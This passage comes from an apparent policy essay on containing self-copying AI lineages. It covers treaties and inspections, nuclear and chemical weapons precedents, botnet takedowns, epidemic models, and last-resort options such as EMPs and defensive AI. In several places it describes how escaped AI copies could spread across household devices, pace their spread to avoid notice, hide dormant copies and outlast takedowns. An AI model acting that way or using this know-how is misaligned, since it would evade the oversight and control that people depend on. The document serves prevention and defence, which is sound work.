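Limiting small models would require training thresholds much lower than those in today's laws. A model the size of the small Qwen model can fall below the European Union's threshold. Scher and colleagues' limit is a tenth of that threshold and would forbid training such a model on more than about 6 trillion tokens. It would also forbid most useful new small models, which people want for privacy, low cost and offline use. The limit would not affect models that are already public. Somebody could make one of those better at spreading by training it further on a billion tokens, which takes only about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, roughly a sixtieth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. A release rule based on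 tests of what a model can do would give up less than a limit on training, but developers in every country would have to follow it.

Securing ordinary devices is less controversial. Britain has banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices since 2024, and a European law due to apply fully in December 2027 will require manufacturers to provide security updates. This approach works against every lineage and doesn't require anyone to know what a device is running. It is slow, because people keep old devices for years and the cheapest brands may ignore the rules. Governments would have to stop the sale of insecure devices and persuade people to unplug those they already own.

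Internet providers could act sooner. They can see how much data a device sends, and to how many addresses, even when they can't read the data. A copy that tries thousands of machines to find one suitable host produces traffic that a camera or TV box normally wouldn't, and a provider could cut the device off without identifying the program. This would reduce privacy, because providers would have to monitor everyone's connection. It would also work less well as more devices become able to host a copy. Once one device in 26 can, a lineage can spread with a few dozen attempts per copy, and those could be stretched over a week to make them harder to notice.

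## How would states check on one another, and who would enforce the rules?

A rule against releasing or launching self-copying models would have to hold almost everywhere, because copies that start in one country can reach others within hours. Governments would need a way to check on one another and a response to any government that cheats or ignores violations. They have decades of experience doing this for nuclear and chemical weapons, and researchers have adapted much of it to large AI data centres. Those methods work poorly for small models, and no treaty limits the spread of such models.

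### A draft treaty

The fullest proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It is meant to prevent superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code and data, then wait for written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. Nobody could use more than 10^23 operations to further train a model that already exists when the treaty starts.

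Within 120 days, each country would gather every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

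The treaty also restricts research, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 16 H100s today would need only one in about two and a half years. Countries would therefore ban or supervise research on more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes this monitoring more feasible.

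An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty and act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director-general could change the thresholds at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The consensus rule creates a serious weakness. If the United States suspected a hidden Chinese data centre, it could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. China would have to open the site within 24 hours if the council approved the visit, but China could veto that approval. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. To make up for this weakness, Scher and colleagues would rely partly on each country's own spying and on whistleblowers, who would get legal protection and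 asylum.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against a country trying to build a superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed. These would include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

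### Would it stop a small replicating model?

Scher and colleagues' proposal would do little to stop people from using model weights that are already public, and it wasn't designed to. They accept that nobody can prevent such use, and note that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

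| Provision | Effect on a small self-copying model |
| --- | --- |
| Limit on new training | prevents many stronger successors; leaves public models as they are |
| Limit on further training | lets anyone train a 27-billion-parameter model on another 62 billion tokens without approval |
| Chips gathered at declared sites | puts most large GPUs under supervision; leaves homes and small offices alone |
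| Checks on how chips are used | could reveal a copy if operators had to account for all their computing, but not if inspectors only looked for training |
| Research restrictions | slow the progress that brings dangerous abilities to cheap machines |
| Whistleblower protection | helps expose an escape that a company or government is hiding |
| Sanctions and force | put pressure on governments, not on copies |

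The research restrictions would probably help most in the long run, because they target the trend that turns household devices into possible hosts. They are also among the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues concede that a hidden project on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

The treaty's timetable is fast by diplomatic standards but slow for containing AI replication. A government accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, and inspectors may then have to wait another 24 hours to enter a site. A lineage that doubled every three days would quadruple in those six days, even if the council decided immediately.

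### What to inspect, and how quickly

Harack and colleagues treat the scope of inspection as a political choice. Governments could check only the newest AI chips, add older ones, or even include gaming graphics cards, which would bring in a "staggering number" of machines. They ask how much a government should worry if a perfect inspection system covered 80% of a rival's hardware. The other 20% might not matter in a race to build the most powerful model, but it would be more than enough to run a lineage of small, self-replicating models.

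Inspections can also expose secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. An AI company would worry about inspectors learning its training methods, and an army would worry about them learning where its computers are.

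One proposal for checking data centres would keep most secrets safe. As a data centre works, it would produce cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that fix the contents of a file without revealing them. Software in a jointly checked data centre would later confirm that the file matches its code and test whether the work followed the rules. Only the result would leave the building. If the software couldn't settle a dispute, human assessors could examine the secret material and then live apart from most of society for a time. The scheme would not work for devices such as television boxes in people's homes.

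How quickly inspectors must find a violation depends on what a cheat can gain before the others respond. Suppose that two governments each get 3 points a year while both comply. A government that cheats gets 5 points a year until the other notices, after which both cheat and get 1. Let w be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year, and k the number of years it takes to notice cheating. Complying pays if

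w^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If detection takes one year, a government will comply as long as it values next year at least half as much as this one. That threshold rises to 79% if detection takes three years and 93% if it takes ten. Slow inspections therefore work only among very patient governments. Harack and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the theory of repeated games.

Nuclear inspectors base their timetable on a country's break-out time, roughly how long it would need to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium go missing. A month would be far too slow for an AI lineage that doubled every three days. Companies and network operators would have to monitor continuously themselves, while foreign inspectors checked that they did.

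### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have caught and missed

The IAEA checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of the material at more than 700 declared facilities, with the help of about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

In 1992, inspectors' samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite images pointed to hidden waste sites. When the IAEA demanded access to the sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiations delayed its departure until 2003. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors had caught the violation. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept building weapons.

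International inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme during the 1980s. They regularly visited the country's main nuclear site to check what Iraq had declared, while scientists worked on the programme in other buildings there. Outsiders learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places, though countries can choose whether to accept it.

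The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors. In 2003, the United States led an invasion over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. A government that hides things to protect itself can look the same as one that is cheating, so designers of AI inspections have good reason to take secrecy seriously.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons. Inspectors from its organisation, the OPCW, oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, which was completed in 2023. They still visit industrial chemical plants. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it didn't declare everything. OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. The United States and its allies had bombed Syrian targets long before the investigators finished. Members suspended Syria's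 voting rights in 2021, four years after the attack.

The inspectors fared worse in Russia. In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention.

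Both regimes have worked well at declared sites and poorly at hidden ones, and a self-copying agent would be most likely to spread at undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show that governments can adopt a measure, not that the measure will work.

Governments don't always insist on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has none because, according to Harack and colleagues, the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, and because inspections could have exposed biotechnology companies' trade secrets. But for chemical weapons, countries spent decades working out how to check compliance before they would agree to a ban. Unless governments come to see an AI escape as a serious threat to their own security, they may settle for a treaty with no inspections.

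### Courts and chip embargoes

A treaty binds governments, which have to pass laws that bind companies and individuals. The United States did this for chemical weapons in 1998. For AI replication, such laws could make it a crime to launch a self-copying agent without permission or to hide an escape. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

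Penalties deter people who expect to get caught. If a company stood to gain $10 million from a reckless launch and saw a 5% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to make the launch a bad bet. Investigators would also need evidence from abroad. The United Nations adopted a cybercrime convention in December 2024 that would make it easier to share evidence and extradite suspects, and more than 60 countries signed it in October 2025. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and even then a government could refuse to cooperate.

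Governments could also use chips as leverage. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, members would refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. This would give countries planning large data centres a reason to join, but it would work slowly because chips already in use last for several years.

Chips that need a regularly renewed licence would allow faster enforcement. Harack and colleagues point out that if the other side issued the licences, a country that left the agreement would no longer be able to use its chips. Few governments would give a rival that much power over their economy. Several countries could share control, but if all of them had to approve each licence, any one could block it.

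Either measure could be a reasonable response to a government that refused to shut down copies in its data centres, but neither would remove a copy from a gaming computer.

### Sabotage and force

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modeled on nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, a government that tried to gain a decisive advantage through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for governments to agree in advance on an escalation ladder, running from espionage through covert sabotage to open attack, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

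Critics doubt that the arrangement would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that the arrangement needs clear red lines that rivals can monitor, and AI projects with security strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing model weights but weak enough for rival governments to break in. That range is very narrow, and security that fell below it would make theft easier, which is one way a lineage could start.

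*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that there may always be someone who hasn't heard or accepted the message. Progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. MAIM could also raise the risk of nuclear escalation, though the paper acknowledges that an unrestrained AI race would too.

MAIM could discourage a government from using a self-replicating agent as a weapon, because that government has something to lose. It would do much less to prevent an accident or stop a small group. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that deterrence fails if extremists get hold of the technology, and proposes keeping chips and dangerous capabilities away from them. That is no longer possible for small open-weight models. Sabotage is also risky, because a tool that spreads by itself, as Stuxnet did, could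 become the kind of escape it was meant to prevent.

Some supporters of a ban would even enforce it with military strikes. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The attack damaged the sites, but within weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. Bombing a data centre might stop a training run, but it would not affect copies on home devices, and it could end the cooperation the attackers needed to find those copies.

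### When no government is responsible

States can punish a violation only if they know who committed it. Harack and colleagues think this helps explain why cyberattacks are common and wars between countries are rare, since the victim of a cyberattack often doesn't know who to blame, while the attacker in a war is usually obvious.

A lineage could be even harder to trace, because there may be no government behind it. Palisade's chain of copies involved a Chinese model and machines in four other countries. If that had been a real escape, five countries would have had some connection to it without any of them having ordered it.

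False accusations would be common even with good investigators. Suppose that a government is behind one escape in ten, and that investigators correctly blame a government in 80% of those cases and wrongly blame a government in 10% of the rest. Out of 100 escapes, they would accuse a government 17 times and be wrong nine times. Accusations with that error rate might justify asking questions, but not sanctions or an airstrike.

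A better rule would make every government responsible for removing copies from machines on its territory, whoever launched them. Inspectors would then have to prove only that the copies were there and that the government had failed to act. Countries with few technical staff would need help complying, or the rule would punish them for being poor.

Prompt reporting would matter as much, and governments have often avoided it. Harack and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union tried to keep the Chernobyl nuclear accident secret. A government might hide an escape to protect a national AI company, especially if it expected punishment for admitting the escape. Treaty members could encourage honesty by promising not to penalise a government that reports an escape quickly and lets others help.

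### Diplomacy in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

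The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but it has no inspectors and its declarations don't bind members. The most useful result it could produce on AI replication would be a shared duty to disclose incidents, since other countries can't look for copies until they know an AI has escaped.

The United States and China are still talking, but much of the time they are arguing. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using the outputs of American models on an industrial scale to train their own. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended the technique at talks in July as standard practice. Scher and colleagues would start with hotlines between officials, joint declarations and voluntary exchanges of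 information, which are more modest steps than their full treaty. The two governments could adopt those measures without resolving their trade disputes.

The United Nations has a process for discussing AI but no power to enforce rules on it. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence but doesn't set rules, and it doesn't cover military uses. A month later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

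### Would governments agree to strict rules?

In early 2025, the research organisation RAND surveyed 24 American experts, who rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports that the experts had limited confidence in most of the measures, and that their doubts about feasibility grew with each round. They gave the highest ratings to voluntary safety standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. They gave the lowest to mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what. They also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

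The survey was small and mainly covered American measures rather than treaties. It also took place before the replication experiments and agent break-ins of 2026, so opinions may have changed. But the measures its respondents found least promising are the ones a strict treaty would require of every member.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* is more hopeful, arguing that countries would sign a ban on superintelligence, and help enforce it, once their leaders understood that building one would kill everyone, including them. Even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, hasn't used them, because its leaders don't want to die. If one government still disagreed, a coalition of major powers could make defiance too dangerous. Scher and colleagues make much the same argument, but they work at the institute that the book's authors lead, so their agreement isn't independent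 support.

The argument is weaker for small replicating models. A government could agree that a lineage would do serious harm and still want open-weight models for its companies and army, expecting to cope with the occasional escape. It might think the chance of an escape was small, or that other countries would suffer most of the harm.

However, governments have a selfish reason to cooperate. Russia has tolerated criminal gangs that attack foreign computers and leave Russian ones alone, but no government could rely on a similar arrangement with an AI lineage that nobody controls. Even if the lineage's creator told it to avoid one country, a later copy might drop the instruction, so that country's government would also need warnings from abroad and help with removing copies.

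## If a lineage got loose, could it be wiped out?

Defenders could probably wipe out a lineage while it was small and ran on rented servers. Once it had spread to millions of household devices, some copies would probably survive for years, judging by how long ordinary computer worms have lasted. Governments have no reliable emergency measure for that, so most of the useful work has to happen before a lineage spreads that far.

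### Conficker

In October 2008, Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw in Windows. Four weeks later, a worm called Conficker began spreading to computers without the fix. One security firm estimated in January 2009 that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites reports of 7 million to 15 million infected machines.

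Each machine infected with Conficker checked a new set of 250 web addresses each day for orders from the worm's author. The author needed to register only one of them, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the bodies that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to block the addresses. The author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group had less than three weeks to coordinate with more than 100 countries.

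The Conficker Working Group kept the worm's author from controlling most of the network of infected machines, though a few slips let the author update nearly a million of them. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US government based on interviews with 15 members, reports that the members considered this their biggest success. They considered the clean-up their biggest failure, because millions of machines still had the worm.

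The defenders had put their own servers at the addresses that the Conficker worm contacted, so they had a record of every infected machine that connected. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed more than five years of these records from 62 countries. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the worm appeared, even though its author had abandoned it long before. After the peak, the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37% each year. At that rate, a million infections would take about 30 years to fall to one.

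Several countries, including Germany and Japan, had national programmes that helped internet providers warn customers and clean their machines, but Conficker didn't disappear measurably faster there. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Conficker also switched off Windows updates and blocked antivirus websites, which made infected machines harder to clean.

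The clean-up may have been slow partly because Conficker was harmless once its author had lost control of it, and some internet providers decided that removing it wasn't worth the trouble. People would presumably try harder against an AI lineage that was doing damage. But Asghari and colleagues found that neglected machines attract other malware. Depending on how they matched the records, 6% to 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also had Conficker.

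### Takedowns that held and takedowns that didn't

In 2019, French police took over the server that controlled a botnet, a network of computers hijacked by a worm called Retadup. Most of the computers were in Latin America. When a copy of the worm contacted the server for commands, the server sent one that made the copy delete itself. This cleaned more than 850,000 computers, and Retadup is not known to have come back. The method worked because every copy depended on the same server and ran whatever commands it sent.

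Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to deliver other malware, came back after police took it down. Police in eight countries seized its servers in January 2021, and in April they used their own update to remove it from infected machines. By November, criminals were rebuilding it using machines that another botnet, TrickBot, had already infected. The police had removed the copies, but the program still existed and people still wanted to use it.

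Mozi, a botnet of household devices such as routers and video recorders, has kept running without its operators. It has no central server, because infected devices pass the program directly to one another. In late 2023, either its makers or the Chinese authorities sent out a kill switch. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen report monitoring the botnet for ten months in 2025 and finding an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day, although many people had considered it finished after the kill switch.

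Nobody seems to be maintaining Mozi. The newest flaw it exploits dates from 2022, and no new version appeared during the study. Half the infections lasted less than about ten hours, yet the total stayed roughly level, so thousands of new infections a day must have replaced the old ones. In September 2025, infections jumped in Pakistan, where the number of infected addresses at one internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014, possibly because old, insecure devices had come online there.

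An AI lineage could be as easy to stop as Retadup if every copy relied on one company's commercial model. If each copy carried its own weights, the lineage would be more like Mozi, but it could also look for new flaws when the old ones stopped working.

### Why a few well-connected machines matter

Some computer worms and viruses linger at low levels for years, although simple epidemic models predict that weakly infectious ones should die out. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani offered an explanation in *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (2001). In their model, an infected machine can infect any machine it is linked to, and a cleaned machine can be reinfected.

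Let λ (lambda) be the average number of times an infected machine would pass the infection along any one of its links before someone cleans it. The infection persists if λ is greater than

⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links per machine and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squares of those numbers. Squaring gives a lot of weight to hubs, the machines with very many links.

In a network of 10,000 machines with five links each, the threshold is 5/25, or 0.2. In another network of the same size, 9,990 machines have four links each and ten hubs have 1,000 each. The average number of links is still about five, but the average of the squared numbers is about 1,016, so the threshold falls to 0.005. An infection with a λ of 0.05 would die out in the first network but persist in the second, where an infected hub would pass it on about 50 times.

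Protecting the ten hubs would raise the threshold to about 0.3, enough to end the infection. Protecting ten random machines would achieve almost nothing, because there is a 99% chance that none would be a hub.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani applied the formula to "scale-free" networks, in which most machines have few links and a few have very many. In the type they studied, ⟨k²⟩ increases without limit as the network grows, so the threshold approaches zero, and in an infinitely large network even the weakest infection would persist.

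Later work changed parts of this result. Real networks are finite, so their thresholds are low but not zero, and tightly knit local groups can raise them. Some statisticians doubt that strictly scale-free networks are common. But the mathematicians Shirshendu Chatterjee and Rick Durrett proved in 2009 that the threshold also vanishes in random networks where large hubs are rarer than the 2001 result required. This happens because a hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting one another for a very long time.

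The model also assumes that people clean hubs no faster than other machines, but companies usually watch their important servers more closely. It further assumes that infections travel only along fixed links, but Conficker and Mozi could try addresses all over the internet, so their spread depended less on those links. The result applies better inside a company, where one login server may connect to thousands of computers.

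An AI lineage could have hubs of its own. If small devices rely on a model running on another machine, as in the worm that Guan and colleagues tested, shutting down that machine would leave them unable to plan until they found another. Mozi has a different kind of hub. Eighty-three long-lived devices, or 0.02% of the network, appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the others. Mohammed and colleagues suggest targeting such devices. That might stop infected machines from finding one another, but each could still search the internet for new victims.

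### Would an AI lineage pass the eradication test?

The conditions that ecologists use for pests give a rough idea of when people could eradicate an AI lineage.

| Condition | A few hundred copies on rented servers | Copies on millions of household devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal outpaces copying, even when few copies are left | probably | probably not |
| Nothing re-enters from outside | no, if the weights are public | no |
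| Defenders can reach every copy | probably | no |
| Defenders can find the last copies | uncertain | probably not |

If a lineage doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove more than 21% of its copies every day, beyond those it was already losing, to make it shrink. The Conficker worm shrank by about 0.13% a day. A hosting company can shut down a rented server within minutes of deciding to, so removing 21% a day is realistic for rented servers. Nobody has cleaned household devices nearly that fast. Automatic security updates could do it, but many cheap devices never receive them.

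After a lineage seemed to be gone, people could restart an open-weight model from any stored download. That would technically be a new escape rather than the old lineage surviving, but the difference would matter little to the people dealing with it. The lineage could also leave dormant copies. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a hostile AI might hide such copies on consumer devices and wake them when the response winds down.

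To wipe out a lineage, defenders need access to every machine that has a copy, including those in countries that won't cooperate and those whose owners ignore warnings. Gruetzemacher points out that shutting down data centres or parts of the network works only if the AI depends on equipment that the authorities control. Even simple agents could be hard to eradicate if many of them were running on consumer devices.

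The last copies of a runaway AI could be hard to find. Machines infected with Conficker were unusually easy to count because they kept contacting addresses that the defenders owned. Devices infected with Mozi send their contact list to anyone who requests it. An AI copy would not need to do either, and a copy that had stopped running would produce no traffic.

### How would anyone know it was gone?

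Checking machines at random could show that a lineage was rare, but not that it was gone. If inspectors examined a million of the world's 25 billion or so connected devices and found nothing, up to about 75,000 infected devices could remain, by the same 3/n rule as for years without a failure. To be 95% sure of finding at least one surviving copy, they would have to check about 26% of all devices if ten copies survived, and 95% if only one did.

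It would be easier to wait and see whether the lineage grew back. Suppose that monitors reliably notice any lineage with 1,000 copies. A single surviving copy that doubled every three days would reach that size in a month, so several quiet months would be good evidence that no such copy existed. If better security had lengthened the doubling time to 60 days, it would take about 20 months. Smallpox officials similarly required at least two years of active searching after the last known case before declaring a region free of the disease.

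Defenders could test their detection by planting harmless programs that behave like the lineage. If search teams found 90 out of 100, they could roughly estimate how many real copies they were missing, though real copies might hide better than the decoys.

A dormant copy is a stored file that can outlast any deadline, so officials couldn't rule out dormant copies by waiting. They could reasonably announce that no active copies remained, but they would have to keep watching afterwards.

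Officials would also have to decide when to lift emergency restrictions. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an AI from acting freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If officials reconnected a network before neutralisation was complete, the lineage could start growing again from whatever was left. Leaving the restrictions in place or replacing the affected equipment would be safer, but Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would accept either unless the damage had been close to existential.

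### Three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. It considers only measures that might work worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help.

#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with time between them for the atmosphere to recover.

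Even an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might not wipe out the AI. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. The power grid would be more exposed, and people would need electricity to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

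#### Shutting down the internet

The internet has no off switch. The United States might try to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are American. But other computers keep their own copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for up to a day. An AI could also bypass the system by using numerical addresses directly.

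Stopping the companies that carry traffic between networks would do more, but many of them are outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though some would take other routes.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every machine and organise that work without the internet.

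#### Defensive AI

Vermeer considers two kinds of program that would spread from machine to machine to fight the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would use up the computing power it needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other options, but nobody has built them. A hunter/killer under tight human control might be too limited to win, but giving it more freedom might turn it into a second rogue AI.

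A cruder version of the idea went wrong in 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's fix. Welchia itself produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three offers a reliable solution, so prevention is essential. The paper is a preliminary look at extreme measures and leaves out local ones, such as cutting the power to a data centre, so it gives little reason to think that a small lineage would be impossible to remove. No sensible government would use nuclear weapons against something as limited as a botnet of TV boxes, and the paper suggests that governments shouldn't count on a last resort if they miss the chance to act early.

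### What happened when officials rehearsed a response

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025 to see how the US government might respond to rogue agents. The 50 participants played the president's senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were mostly researchers.

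The exercise began with a huge cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were spreading worldwide and had started taking over factories.

The players struggled to choose a response before they knew the cause. They wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if an AI had escaped. They couldn't do both, and a wrong guess could have turned the country they most needed into an enemy. In all four runs, players wanted to have set up a private channel to Beijing in advance for this kind of emergency.

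They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might have been compromised. But they didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or how to shut down only those. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and the government had no ready way to coordinate with their owners. Some players suggested asking the public to destroy dangerous robots and vehicles, while others worried that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

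The scenario was much worse than a young lineage would be, and the organisers wrote it to expose missing plans and abilities, not to test whether a response would succeed. Still, the players' uncertainty about who was responsible seems realistic. The organisers ended that uncertainty after a week, but by then a lineage that doubled every three days would have grown about fivefold.

### Cheaper measures that work earlier

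Less dramatic measures could together push a lineage's reproduction number below 1. If it started at 3.3 and three measures each blocked 30% of new copies, it would fall to 1.13, and the lineage would still grow. A fourth would bring it to 0.79. This assumes that the measures fail independently, but one stolen administrator password might get an agent past several of them.

Automatic updates are the most useful of these measures. Asghari and colleagues found that, other things being equal, Conficker infections peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in countries with low rates. People with pirated software often turn updates off. The researchers recommend installing security fixes by default, even on unlicensed copies of Windows.

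Fixes also need to arrive faster than they used to. Conficker's victims had at least four weeks to update. The AI worm built by Guan and colleagues exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. To do this, it read security notices during the experiment, which companies have to publish so that customers know what to fix.

Separating networks limits how far a copy can get from any one machine. A company can keep its cameras and printers away from its servers, and a hospital can keep its medical equipment off the public internet. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that disconnect systems when something goes wrong, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. False alarms would cut off people who had done nothing wrong, so the first breakers should probably protect systems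 that can safely stop for an hour.

Companies can also cancel stolen passwords and access keys, which can shut out many copies at once without anyone having to find them. If a company doesn't know which ones an agent has taken, it may have to replace them all. It will need to clean the infected machines first, or the agent could steal the new ones.

Warnings must also reach other defenders quickly. During the Conficker outbreak, experts relied on personal contacts to alert the US government. The Rendon Group recommended an official early-warning procedure and a small paid staff to support the volunteers. For AI, a useful alert would describe how the agent behaves and which model it uses, since an agent can rewrite its own code and make earlier descriptions of it obsolete.

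Somebody also needs the legal authority to act on an alert. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had, with a court's permission, deleted a spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. Governments could prepare similar orders in advance for isolating machines with AI copies on them, just as Alberta had its pest law in place before any rats arrived. Delay would matter because a lineage that doubled every three days would grow 128-fold in three weeks, which is how long the Conficker group had to organise its largest effort.

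### The optimists' reply

Defenders would have far more computing power than most lineages. A single data centre with 100,000 high-end chips would have about 2,500 times as much as two million hijacked TV boxes. Vermeer notes that a rogue AI would have to scrounge for hardware while fighting off the owners' defences, whereas a defensive AI could use whole data centres openly.

Defenders would probably have better models too, since the strongest closed models are some months ahead of anything people can download. Defenders could use these models to find flaws before a lineage did, write fixes and search network records for signs of copying.

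These advantages are the best reason to expect that people could defeat an early lineage. They would shrink if the lineage got into large data centres or if somebody stole a leading closed model. They also do little for devices that nobody updates. Microsoft had written the fix for Conficker before the worm existed, but defenders lacked a way to get it onto other people's computers.

Another, more hopeful RAND paper proposes that critical infrastructure could be protected even from a superintelligent AI with practical safeguards, such as physically disconnecting important systems, limiting how much data can pass between them, and requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that humans have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet, for example, got into Iranian equipment that had no internet connection.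 The critique still counts it as a large advantage that this approach would protect against an AI from any source, including one built on a public model.

The objection is weaker for the lineages that seem possible now. Even on an undefended network, more than half of the Toronto worm's break-in attempts failed. Ordinary security could stop many agents of that kind, and defenders could use their better models to improve that security, as long as the machines' owners give them access.

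## What would permanent prevention cost, and is it the right aim?

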